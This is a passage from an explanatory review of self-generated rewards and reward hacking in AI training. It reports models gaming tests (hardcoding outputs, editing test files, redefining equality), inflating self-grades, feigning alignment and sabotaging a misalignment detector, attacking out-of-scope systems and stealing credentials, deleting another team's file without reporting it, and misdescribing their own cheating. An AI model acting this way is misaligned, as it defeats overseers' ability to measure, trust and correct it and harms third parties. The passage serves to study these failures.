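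$$r(o)=\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_i \mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,p_i)=-\frac{1}{|o|\,|V|}\sum_i\sum_{j\in V}\log\big(|V|\,p_i(j)\big)$$

With a vocabulary of two tokens, an even split earns 0, a 90/10 split earns about 0.51 and a 99/1 split about 1.61.

Other methods from 2025 reward low *entropy*, a measure of how widely the probabilities are spread:

$$r(o)=-\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_i H(p_i),\qquad H(p)=-\sum_{j\in V}p(j)\log p(j)$$

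The same three splits earn −0.69, −0.33 and −0.06. The correct answer appears in neither formula.

*Test-time reinforcement learning* (TTRL), which Yuxin Zuo and colleagues published in 2025, rewards agreement. The model writes *N* solutions to a question, and the most common final answer serves as the answer key:

$$r(y_i)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y_i \text{ ends in the most common answer}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

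The name reflects the fact that the method can train on the test questions themselves, without seeing their answers.

*Self-rewarding language models*, which Weizhe Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2024, are trained using the grades they give their own answers. The model writes several answers to a prompt and scores each one by following grading instructions. The best and worst answers form a pair, and direct preference optimisation trains the model to favour the better one. The updated model then writes and grades the next batch. A more direct version uses the grade itself as the reward.

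### Majority voting on two questions

Suppose a model answers one question correctly in 60 per cent of its samples and gives the same wrong answer in the other 40 per cent. On a second question, it gives the correct answer in 40 per cent of its samples and a single wrong answer in the other 60 per cent.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out what voting does to such shares. Let *p* be the majority answer's current share, and let training carry a KL penalty with weight β for moving away from the current policy. The policy that maximises the penalised reward gives the majority answer a share of

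$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}$$

Each round therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by *e*^(1/β). With β = 1 the factor is about 2.72, and the correct answer's share changes as follows.

| Rounds of training | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | 92% | 8% |
| 3 | 97% | 3% |

Real training makes one small update after each vote, so it covers only part of each step. He and colleagues prove that the majority's share still approaches 100 per cent if the same answer wins every vote and every update raises its share. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar proof. With few samples, different answers can win different votes. In a vote among nine samples, the correct answer to the second question would win about 27 per cent of the time.

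Average accuracy on these two questions stays at 50 per cent. But if three questions in four resemble the first, accuracy rises from 55 per cent towards 75 per cent, because the model's first attempt now matches the answer a vote would have chosen. This *sharpening* helps as long as the model's most common answers are mostly right.

He and colleagues also trained a small model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with an entropy-based reward. In 22 cases, training only made the model more confident in its initial answer, right or wrong. In the other three, its preferred answer changed between right and wrong.

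### Early gains

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems with different rewards. The last two columns give scores for writing code (LiveCodeBench) and predicting a program's output (CRUXEval), which the training did not include.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Known answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
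| Most common answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Rewarding self-certainty worked nearly as well in mathematics as rewarding matches to known answers, and it worked better on code. Zhao and colleagues suggest that self-certainty generalises better because it rewards the whole response and not only the final answer. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 0.2 to 71.1 per cent on GSM8K with self-certainty, but much of this gain probably came from learning to produce a readable answer, since the model had started out writing repetitive nonsense in response to chat-style prompts.

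Sharpening can't account for everything, though. In the two-question example, the winner of the vote never changes. But *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) reports that TTRL raised the accuracy of a 64-sample vote by Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 from 66.4 to 85.2 per cent, so the majority answer to many questions must have changed from wrong to right.

Their explanation is that a model learns from many questions at once, all of which change the same parameters. In their measurements, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong vote therefore has little effect on the model's answer to its own question, but it does harm if it pushes the parameters in the same direction as the other wrong votes. As a batch gets larger, the useful signal that questions share grows in proportion to the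 number of questions, while unrelated errors grow only with its square root. Quadrupling the batch thus halves the errors relative to the signal.

To test this, Wilson and colleagues corrupted the true rewards for one set of answers and compared the resulting update with the correct one. They measured the cosine of the angle between the two updates, corrected for sampling noise, where 1 means the same direction. Flipping about 20 per cent of the rewards at random left the cosine at about 1. Flipping the same share by a rule based on answer length reduced it to 0.29, and flipping 31 per cent by such a rule made the update point slightly away from the correct direction. Majority voting behaved like the random flips.

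Before a training run on Qwen3-4B-Base, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest test problems. After 20 steps of vote-based training on other problems, it was correct on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. Training with majority rewards raised the accuracy of the vote on all of MATH-500 from 74.7 to 77.2 per cent, while training with known answers raised it to 84.5 per cent. Wilson and colleagues also warn that Qwen models improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness, so other model families may gain less.

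### Later collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) ran vote-based training for longer. At each step, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 problems. At its best, it scored about twice as high as the starting model on three held-out competition tests. With two of the three training sets, it matched a model trained on known answers. With the third, DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, it peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about three quarters of the score that training on known answers eventually reached. Its accuracy then collapsed while its reward jumped.

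By then the model was writing what looked like random tokens, followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Sharpening the answers to each question separately wouldn't have this effect, because accuracy in the example would settle near 75 per cent. But a model can also earn the maximum vote reward every time by ignoring the questions and answering 7 to everything, because its answers then always agree.

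Wilson and colleagues' analysis suggests why a drift towards such a policy could reinforce itself. When wrong votes all name the same answer, their errors share a pattern and should stop cancelling out. The training run in the analysis lasted about 20 steps, too short to test this.

He and colleagues compared five self-generated rewards on DAPO using Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and tuned the settings for each. Nearly every setting eventually made the model worse, and the most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps. The form of the collapse depended on the formula:

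- Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens favours short answers. Three tokens with a probability of 0.9 each score 0.73, and ten score 0.35. The model's answers became too brief.
- Averaging entropy over the answer favours padding with predictable text, and the model began to repeat itself.
- Self-certainty and majority voting declined more slowly.

*Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a milder collapse under majority voting. The model kept most of its reasoning intact but inserted the same kind of self-consistent wrong answer at the end. Its scores on tests of code and general knowledge hardly changed. Under certainty and entropy rewards, the model concentrated probability on a small set of tokens.

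The starting model also matters. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model specialised in mathematics, remained stable under majority voting. Even it collapsed after about 200 steps of self-certainty training. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) found that four certainty-based rewards helped early in training on code, but that the risk of reinforcing wrong programs then grew.

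He et al. propose testing a model's potential by how long it takes to collapse. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, seven models lasted between 14 and 195 steps, and those that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training on known answers. The researchers say the test needs no answer key, but they define collapse by comparing the model's rewards with the true ones.

### When the grade is the reward

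Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested the direct form of self-grading, in which a model writes an answer and then a grade between 0 and 1, which becomes its reward. If the answer deserves 0.2, the model gets 0.8 more reward by giving itself a 1 than by grading honestly.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B for 500 rounds on film-review classification, single-digit arithmetic and one-sentence news summaries. For comparison, they also trained models that graded themselves but received an outside score as their reward, and models that did not grade themselves.

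The effect was largest for summaries. Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while the measured quality of its summaries was about 0.05, compared with 0.20 for the model that gave no grades. The average grade exceeded measured quality by about 0.92 when grades set the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't, so the link to the reward explains only part of the gap. The quality measure counts words shared with a reference summary, so it gives low scores to good summaries that use different words. This may explain some of the rest. The gap for film reviews was about 0.20 when grades set the reward. Mistral still got 75 per cent of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades.

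Inflated grades also remove the incentive to do the task well. The training algorithm strengthens outputs that score above a running average, so once nearly every grade is 1, it no longer favors good answers over bad ones.

Yuan and colleagues' method is less exposed to this failure because it uses grades only to rank answers to the same prompt, and adding the same amount to every grade leaves the ranking unchanged. But if the grader gave confident mistakes higher grades than better answers, training would still make such mistakes more likely.

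Self-grading can work better when answers are easy to check. He et al. trained two Qwen3 models on a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression equal to a target number, using the models' own judgements of their solutions as the reward. Both beat models trained with an entropy reward. The judgements became less accurate around training step 200 and then recovered, while the true success rate kept rising. The smaller base model learned with only one of two checking prompts, but an instruction-tuned version learned with both and improved from above 60 per cent to above 80.

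### Stopping early, freezing the judge and adding known answers

The simplest remedy is to stop training before the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1 per cent of DAPO, about 174 problems with known answers, and tracked the model's accuracy on them to find its peak. Accuracy on their other tests peaked at nearly the same step, so stopping there kept almost all the model's gains, though stopping early can't produce further improvement.

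Freezing the model that supplies the reward has produced mixed results. Shafayat and colleagues trained on stored majority votes from the original model. Training was much more stable than with fresh votes, and performance was comparable. Zhao and colleagues froze the model that measured self-certainty. Within about 100 steps, the policy learned to add an already solved problem to its answer, which raised its score while accuracy collapsed. This did not happen when the scoring model changed along with the policy.

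The two frozen judges differ in how a policy can exploit them. With stored labels, only one final answer per question earns the reward, so extra text can't increase it. A frozen scorer evaluates whatever the policy writes and can give high scores to unfamiliar text, much as a fixed reward model can. Stored labels may slow learning, however. Wilson and colleagues found that labels from the original model were nearly as accurate as fresh votes but produced far less of the useful update.

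Choosing the training problems carefully also helped. Shafayat and colleagues trained on the third of the DAPO problems where the model's votes were most unanimous, which can be selected without known answers. Reward hacking didn't appear in three passes through this subset, and the model performed about as well as when trained with known answers on the full set. Training on only 32 or 128 problems let He and colleagues avoid collapse for 600 steps, while sets of 512 or more led to reward hacking. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that on a small set the samples for each question soon all agree and so earn the same reward, which leaves nothing to reinforce.

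Mixing in verified answers is so far mostly a proposal. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* recommends it as future work, as do Shafayat and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues. A small share may not be enough. Suppose an honest model agrees with its own majority 80 per cent of the time and is right 60 per cent of the time. If a tenth of the questions have known answers, its average reward is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.78. A model that gives the same wrong answer to every question earns 0.9. The honest model earns more only when over a quarter of the questions have known answers. In the earlier experiments on process rewards, checking a tenth of the final answers didn't reliably prevent hacking.

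### Training without an outside correction

In the voting example, training would proceed exactly as before if the correct and wrong answers to the first question were swapped. A reward that a model generates for itself can depend on which answer is true only through what the model has already learned. A rising reward is therefore no evidence of rising accuracy, and in the DAPO runs accuracy fell as the reward rose.

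He and colleagues conclude that such rewards can't keep adding new abilities, because they only amplify the model's existing preferences. Wilson and colleagues' experiment, in which some wrong majority answers became correct, shows that this limit is looser than the voting example implies, since what a model knows about some questions can correct its answers to others. Similarly, when He and colleagues trained on 32 problems chosen because the majority answer was usually wrong, accuracy on two competition tests still improved.

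Without correction, a given run may still avoid collapse, as the small training sets show, but someone outside the training loop has to check for it. For mathematics, the 174 problems that Shafayat and colleagues set aside were enough to detect it. For summaries and other work without an answer key, the check would need human judges or a reward model, which make errors of their own.

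## Reward hacking: definitions, proofs and flaws inherited from the core reward

In the DAPO runs, the reward rose while accuracy collapsed, so anyone with the answer key could recognise the reward hacking afterwards. Researchers have tried to define reward hacking precisely enough to tell whether a reward allows it before training starts. By the strictest definition, nearly every intermediate reward allows it. A derived reward that accurately tracks a flawed core reward will also lead the agent to the same flaw.

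### When two rewards rank policies in opposite orders

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards *hackable* over a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ with

$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

where *J*₁ and *J*₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. Switching from π to π′ raises one return and lowers the other. Ties don't count. Two rewards are automatically unhackable if they rank all the policies in the same order, which makes them *equivalent*, or if one of them gives every policy the same return, which makes it *trivial*.

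In one example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each clean room at 1. If the robot is rewarded only for the attic, it will prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. If it gets a reward of 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, the robot's reward and the owner's are an unhackable pair, because leaving out one room of equal value can create a tie but can't reverse a preference.

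That holds only if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, with no randomness. A robot that cleans the attic at random half the time and does nothing else earns 0.5 from the reward and is worth 0.5 to the owner. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen earns 0 but is worth 1, so the first robot earns more reward even though the second is worth more to the owner.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if a set of policies contains an open region, meaning some policy together with all small variations on it, then any two non-trivial rewards that are unhackable over the set must be equivalent. This applies to the set of all policies that can act at random, the set of nearly deterministic policies, and the set of policies within some small margin of the best one, so ignoring obviously bad policies doesn't rule out hacking.

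The reason is that expected return is linear. Let *F*^π(*s*, *a*) be the discounted number of times that policy π takes action *a* in state *s*. Then

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

If a change of policy alters these visit counts by *d*, the two returns change by *R*₁·*d* and *R*₂·*d*. Suppose only two counts can vary freely, with *R*₁ = (1, 0) and *R*₂ = (1, 1). The change *d* = (1, −2) raises the first return by 1 and lowers the second by 1. A change a thousand times smaller also moves the returns in opposite directions, and an open region always has room for a small enough change. This can be avoided only if one reward is a positive multiple of the other, at least over the achievable changes in the counts.

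The result is different for a finite set of policies, which has gaps between its members. Skalse and colleagues start with the true reward and gradually alter it towards one that would reverse some pair of policies. A pair has to tie before it can reverse, and the reward at the first tie is neither hackable nor equivalent to the original. The set of all deterministic policies in a finite environment is finite, which is why the reward for two rooms out of three could pass.

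*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects their theorem about finite sets by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, a reward that doesn't tie them must rank them either as the true reward does or in the opposite order.

### Which intermediate rewards pass

Applying the definition to the guidance gap means comparing the core reward with the total reward used in training. Potential-based shaping is unhackable under its usual conditions, because it shifts every policy's return by the same amount. RUDDER's step rewards are also unhackable if later rewards count as much as earlier ones and the agent receives the final correction. Curiosity bonuses, milestone bonuses and most learned rewards are hackable once the agent can act at random, because they change how some policies rank against each other.

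A training reward can fail this test and still have the right best policy. In the corridor that runs from A through B and C to the Goal, a bonus of 0.1 for entering B left the best policy unchanged. Suppose the agent can also wait at A. If it waits six steps and then walks to the Goal, its core return is 0.43 and its total return is 0.48. If it loops between A and B forever, its core return is 0 and its total return is 0.53. Going straight to the Goal is still best, with a total return of 0.91, but a learner that switches from waiting to looping raises its total return and loses all its core return. The loss is permanent unless training goes on to find the direct route.

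Skalse and colleagues also write that hackability, as they define it, is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They consider the definition arguably too strict because it treats a low proxy reward with a high true reward the same as the reverse. An agent learning to wash dishes could in theory earn a low proxy reward by solving climate change, and the definition would count this as a disagreement, but the agent won't find that policy in training. They worry more about simple policies with a low proxy reward and a high true one. An agent may find these early, when both returns are still rising, and its designers may come to trust the proxy.

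The policies that training reaches are therefore what matters in practice. Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers must restrict the policies or limit the optimisation. They advise using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment.

### Comparison with a starting policy

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define reward hacking relative to a starting point, the *base policy*, such as a model of ordinary human driving. A reward is a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

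A one-step choice between four options illustrates how the two definitions can disagree.

| Option | Base policy's share | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1/3 | 10 | 8 |
| C | 1/3 | 8 | 10 |
| D | 0 | 20 | −50 |

The base policy earns 6 on average under both rewards, and their correlation is 0.93. If D is unavailable, optimising the proxy leads to B, with a true reward of 8. By Laidlaw and colleagues' definition this isn't reward hacking, because 8 is more than 6. By Skalse and colleagues' definition the rewards are hackable, because moving from C to B raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If D is available, optimising the proxy leads to a true reward of −50, and the definitions agree. The correlation is still 0.93, since the base policy never picks D.

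Whether settling on B counts as hacking also depends on how good the base policy is. If the base policy picks C 80 per cent of the time and A and B 10 per cent each, it earns 8.8 and the rewards still correlate strongly, but settling on B now counts as hacking. A proxy that helps improve a poor policy can therefore make a good one worse.

In return for this dependence, the definition gives a usable guarantee. Write π₀ for the base policy, *R̃* for the proxy, *r* for the correlation and σ for the standard deviation of each reward under π₀. Then

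$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_0,R)}{\sigma_R}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_0,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Here *J* is a discounted average per step, and χ² measures how much the new policy's visits to states and actions differ from the base policy's. It equals the ratio of new to old visit frequency, averaged over the new policy's visits, minus 1. For a policy that always picks B, when the base policy splits its choices equally among three actions, χ² is 3 − 1 = 2. The formula then gives a lower bound of 1.87 on the true gain, and the actual gain is 2. For D the ratio is infinite, so the formula gives no guarantee.

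Laidlaw and colleagues turned this into a training method that subtracts a penalty when the policy departs from the states the base policy visits. In a traffic simulator, a policy rewarded for average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway kept moving while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Its true return, which reflects commuting time, was −57,380, compared with −2,280 for the base policy. A policy trained with the penalty had a true return of −1,150.

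The KL penalty used with reward models compares the probabilities of actions, not directly the states they lead to. In simulated diabetes care, where the proxy gave too much weight to the cost of insulin, giving slightly less insulin each time barely changed the action probabilities but eventually produced dangerous glucose levels. With a KL penalty on actions, the policy's true return was −73,400, slightly worse than the base policy's −72,600. Penalizing changes in how often the policy visited each state raised the true return to −47,600. These figures are medians of five runs at the best penalty weight, which the researchers found by measuring the true reward. A designer who has only the proxy would have to choose the weight some other way.

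### Stronger agents and flawed rewards

The traffic and diabetes simulators came from Pan and colleagues' *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), an earlier study of how an agent's ability affects reward hacking. They built nine flawed rewards in four environments and sorted the flaws into three kinds. In the traffic task, the true reward combined commuting time with acceleration. A designer could give acceleration the wrong weight, measure the wrong quantity (average speed instead of commuting time), or measure the right quantity on only part of the road.

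They trained agents on each flawed reward and scored them on the true one. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward than weaker ones. In some cases, agents beyond a certain level of ability abruptly switched to a different kind of behaviour, and the true reward dropped. Developers may not be able to predict such a change from tests on a weaker agent. Skalse and colleagues count hacking in five of the nine settings, so greater ability didn't always lower the true reward.

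Later work on language models partly supports the trend. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes models fine-tuned to exploit flawed scoring on tasks where cheating did little harm. Successful cheating on tasks where it did serious harm rose from 28 to 78 per cent, and the effect was larger in GPT-4.1 than in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. All the tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, which probably made it easier for the cheating to generalise. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) reviews recent evidence and concludes that more capable models hack in more sophisticated ways, which doesn't imply that they hack more often.

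### A faithful step reward for a flawed test

So far we have treated the core reward as correct. Now suppose it is flawed, and a derived reward ranks all policies in the same order. Whenever the core reward ranks one policy above another that serves the intended goal better, the derived reward does too, so the whole specification gap remains even though the guidance gap is zero.

The clearest case is a coding model that is supposed to write a working program and gets a core reward of 1 if the program passes a set of tests. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) built *EvilGenie*, a benchmark in which coding agents can pass the tests without solving the problem, by writing the expected outputs into the program or editing the test files.

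Suppose a developer adds step rewards to such a task. After each step, the developer samples eight continuations, as Math-Shepherd did for mathematics, and rewards the step for the change in the share of continuations that pass. The numbers here are invented.

| Step | Continuations that pass | Step reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the task | 2 of 8 | |
| Agent finds the faulty loop | 4 of 8 | 0.25 |
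| Agent opens the test file for editing instead | 7 of 8 | 0.625 |

Both step rewards are accurate estimates of progress towards a pass, and the reward for the step towards cheating is two and a half times as large. Collecting more samples would make the estimates more precise but wouldn't change which step gets the larger reward.

The step reward could also make cheating easier to learn. Under the core reward alone, an agent that opens the test file but fails to complete the edit earns nothing, so training doesn't encourage it to try again. Under the step reward, it earns 0.625 for opening the file, but only if some of the sampled continuations complete the edit. If none ever does, the step reward may even draw the agent towards honest solutions before it discovers the cheat.

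*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) also includes shortcuts that are harder to see than an edited file, such as skipping a verification step or inferring an answer from data that happens to be near the task. A verification step that never changes the test result earns a step reward of zero, so an agent with limited time would learn to skip it.

Gabor and colleagues found that adding tests the agent couldn't see improved the detection of cheating only slightly. A language model that read the agent's work was highly effective in unambiguous cases. A developer could add its verdict to the reward, but the language model would then be a reward model, and training could over-optimise it like any other.

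### What else a model learns from cheating

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, examines how cheating on coding tasks affects a model's other behaviour. The researchers further trained a pretrained language model on text, 1 per cent of which was invented documents about ways to cheat, such as ending the program with a success code before any test could fail or redefining equality so that every comparison came out true. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on vulnerable coding tasks that Anthropic had used to train Claude Sonnet 3.7.

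The model learned to cheat, and its scores worsened on all six of the study's measures of misalignment. They began to worsen at about the point where cheating succeeded in more than 2 per cent of training episodes. The model pretended to share its developers' aims and cooperated with imagined criminals. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, it also sabotaged work on the study by writing a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. Later training on human feedback made it behave well in conversation but not in programming tasks.

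Particle.news' *Anthropic Study Ties ‘Reward Hacking’ to Broad Misalignment* reports that final misalignment fell by roughly 75 to 90 per cent when the prompt used in training described cheating as acceptable, although the model still cheated more than 99 per cent of the time. Prompts that strictly forbade cheating made the misalignment worse. The flawed test therefore can't account for the wider misbehaviour by itself, because models that exploited it just as often ended up with very different levels of misalignment. The documents had also taught the model how to cheat, so the study doesn't measure how readily a model would find such tricks unaided.

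*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, August 2026) is a follow-up that used a larger model and more varied tasks. The researchers trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus models on 80 production environments that they knew to be vulnerable. They consider the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, a plausible example of what ordinary training might produce if a developer made little effort to prevent reward hacking.

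They then put Hacker-Opus through simulated cybersecurity tests based on real incidents. In one, they told it that it had access to the real internet and that targets outside the exercise were out of scope. It attacked another organisation's systems even after describing them as real. A second simulation was based on the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an evaluation. Hacker-Opus stole credentials, tried to fetch the answer key through Hugging Face and tried to take over the grading program. The checkpoint its training started from never carried out an unauthorised attack.

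Hacker-Opus was also willing to tamper with its own reward function. But it behaved well in tests where there was no clear grader and misbehaving would not raise its score, and Qi and colleagues found no evidence of self-preservation or research sabotage. Its misbehaviour was narrower than that of the model in the 2025 study, which did sabotage research. It was also harder to detect, since ordinary behavioural tests gave little sign of a problem.

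The comparison with the starting checkpoint is good evidence that the training caused the attacks, but weaker evidence about the real incidents. Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude only that reward hacking in training is a plausible risk factor. They expect reward hacking to become harder to remove as models improve.

### Cheating by current models

Reward hacking now affects how well developers can measure what a model can do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. On one task, the model sometimes hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of the secret tests. On another,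 it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

The estimated time horizon depended on how METR treated such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

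METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, and the highest figure is far beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably. METR also notes that the wording of the instructions may affect how often a model cheats.

Asking a model whether it cheated is an unreliable check. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five frontier models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat. When the institute asked models about their own attempts, the models described those attempts as wrong less than half the time.

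In a December 2026 comparison, the safety company Gray Swan found large differences between models. It ran each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeated each variant five times. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a scenario in which an agent had to free space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion. According to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hacked the task in 0.8 per cent of cases, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1 per cent. The rate was 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

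These evaluations measure how often finished models exploit a task's scoring or stated aim. Developers can't use them to determine which kind of intermediate reward is safest, because they don't cover how often a policy exploits a curiosity bonus, a step reward or any other intermediate reward during training. The results are evidence against a simple rule that stronger models hack more often, since one of OpenAI's most advanced models had the lowest rate and a model from Google's lighter Flash line had the highest.

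A low rate of observed cheating can mean that developers removed the tendency to cheat, or that they trained the model to cheat in ways their monitoring misses. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. It would worry more if later models showed much less misbehaviour. METR argues that telling the two explanations apart requires deep access to a developer's internal systems, which an ordinary pre-release evaluation does not provide.

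## When the agent can change its own reward signal

A coding agent that writes the expected outputs into its program exploits a weak test, but the test still works as designed. An agent that edits the test file changes the rule that decides its reward. This is called reward tampering, or wireheading when the agent does it to its own signal. In the classic case, a 1954 experiment, rats could press a button to switch on an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre. They kept pressing it and forgot to eat or sleep.

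### The reward function, its inputs and the world

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two forms of tampering. An agent tampers with the reward function if it changes the rule that turns information into a reward, or corrupts the feedback that trains the rule. It tampers with the function's inputs if it leaves the rule alone but feeds it false information. A self-driving car would do this if it used a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination. The robot that paced around C did neither, because it really did arrive at C each time and the designer's unaltered rule gave a bonus for each arrival.

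Everitt and colleagues illustrate both forms with a grid world in which an agent should push diamonds, and not rocks, into a goal area. The reward function initially has the weights backwards, with +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. The agent can visit a user, who corrects the weights, or step on control squares that flip them. An ordinary reward maximiser sets both weights to +1 and pushes both rocks and diamonds into the goal area. In another version, the agent can stick pictures of diamonds on its camera. It gets the most reward by covering its whole view with them and then going to the goal area.

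One remedy for tampering with the reward function is to have the agent judge possible futures by its current reward function. If the agent takes into account that a corrected reward function would change its later behaviour, it still avoids the user and goes on collecting rocks. If it plans as though its current reward function would guide all its later actions, it has no reason to avoid the user or touch the control squares, and it collects diamonds. For tampering with inputs, Everitt and colleagues suggest computing the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world. An agent that needs accurate beliefs for planning should believe that the diamond on its lens is a picture. This works only if the reward function can interpret those beliefs correctly.

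These remedies remove the agent's incentive to tamper, so they don't address learners that go wrong without one, as happened in recent experiments with rewards based on needs.

### Rewards computed from needs

A *homeostatic* reward pays an agent for meeting its internal needs. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, developed the idea as a theory of animal behaviour. An animal's internal state *H* records quantities such as temperature and blood sugar, each with an ideal level called a setpoint. The *drive* *D*(*H*) measures how far the state is from its setpoints, and the reward is the fall in the drive:

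$$r_t = D(H_t)-D(H_{t+1})$$

Suppose thirst runs from 0 to 1 and the drive is its square. A drink that lowers thirst from 0.5 to 0.1 gives a reward of 0.25 − 0.01 = 0.24. The same drink gives a reward of only 0.16 if it lowers thirst from 0.4 to 0.

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that discounts the future and maximises this reward also minimises its discounted distance from the setpoints. Rearranging the formula makes the reason visible:

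$$D_t-D_{t+1}=[\,\gamma(-D_{t+1})-(-D_t)\,]-(1-\gamma)\,D_{t+1}$$

The bracket is a potential-based shaping term whose potential is −*D*. In a task that never ends, its total depends only on the starting state. The rest of the reward is a small penalty at every step for unmet needs, the only part that behaviour can change. Without discounting, γ is 1 and the penalty disappears. An animal that nearly starved would then earn as much reward as one that ate regularly, provided they started and finished in the same states.

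The reward signal can also be an inaccurate measure of what meets a need. Keramati and Gutkin propose that animals estimate the effect of food from its taste, before digestion, which would explain why saccharin is rewarding although it has no calories. Something can also meet a need without being rewarding. In one experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water in the mouth but not for water delivered straight to the stomach.

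### A ceiling on the total

Take three needs that start at 0.5, with setpoints at zero and a drive equal to the sum of their squares. The starting drive is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. Without discounting, the rewards over an episode of *T* steps add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(D_t-D_{t+1})=D_0-D_T\le 0.75$$

because the drive can't fall below zero. With discounting, the total is

$$D_0-(1-\gamma)\,[\,D_1+\gamma D_2+\dots+\gamma^{T-2}D_{T-1}\,]-\gamma^{T-1}D_T$$

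Everything subtracted from *D*₀ is zero or positive, so the ceiling is still 0.75. Needs that grow back don't raise the ceiling. If all three needs rise from 0 to 0.1, the agent loses 0.03, and it can regain only that 0.03 by meeting them again.

The ceiling on total reward holds only if reward comes solely from changes in the drive. To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin added a fixed bonus for each helping of very tasty food, however full the agent was. The total bonus therefore grew with every helping, and their simulated agent settled above its setpoint.

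Some researchers have proposed bounded rewards of this kind as safer targets, since an agent has little to gain from extreme behaviour. In the November 2026 preprint *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer tested whether the bound protects a reward in practice.

### An agent with a reset button

The experiments used two MiniGrid tasks. In DoorKey, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it must find a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. Finishing earns a core reward between 0.1 and 1, and finishing sooner earns more.

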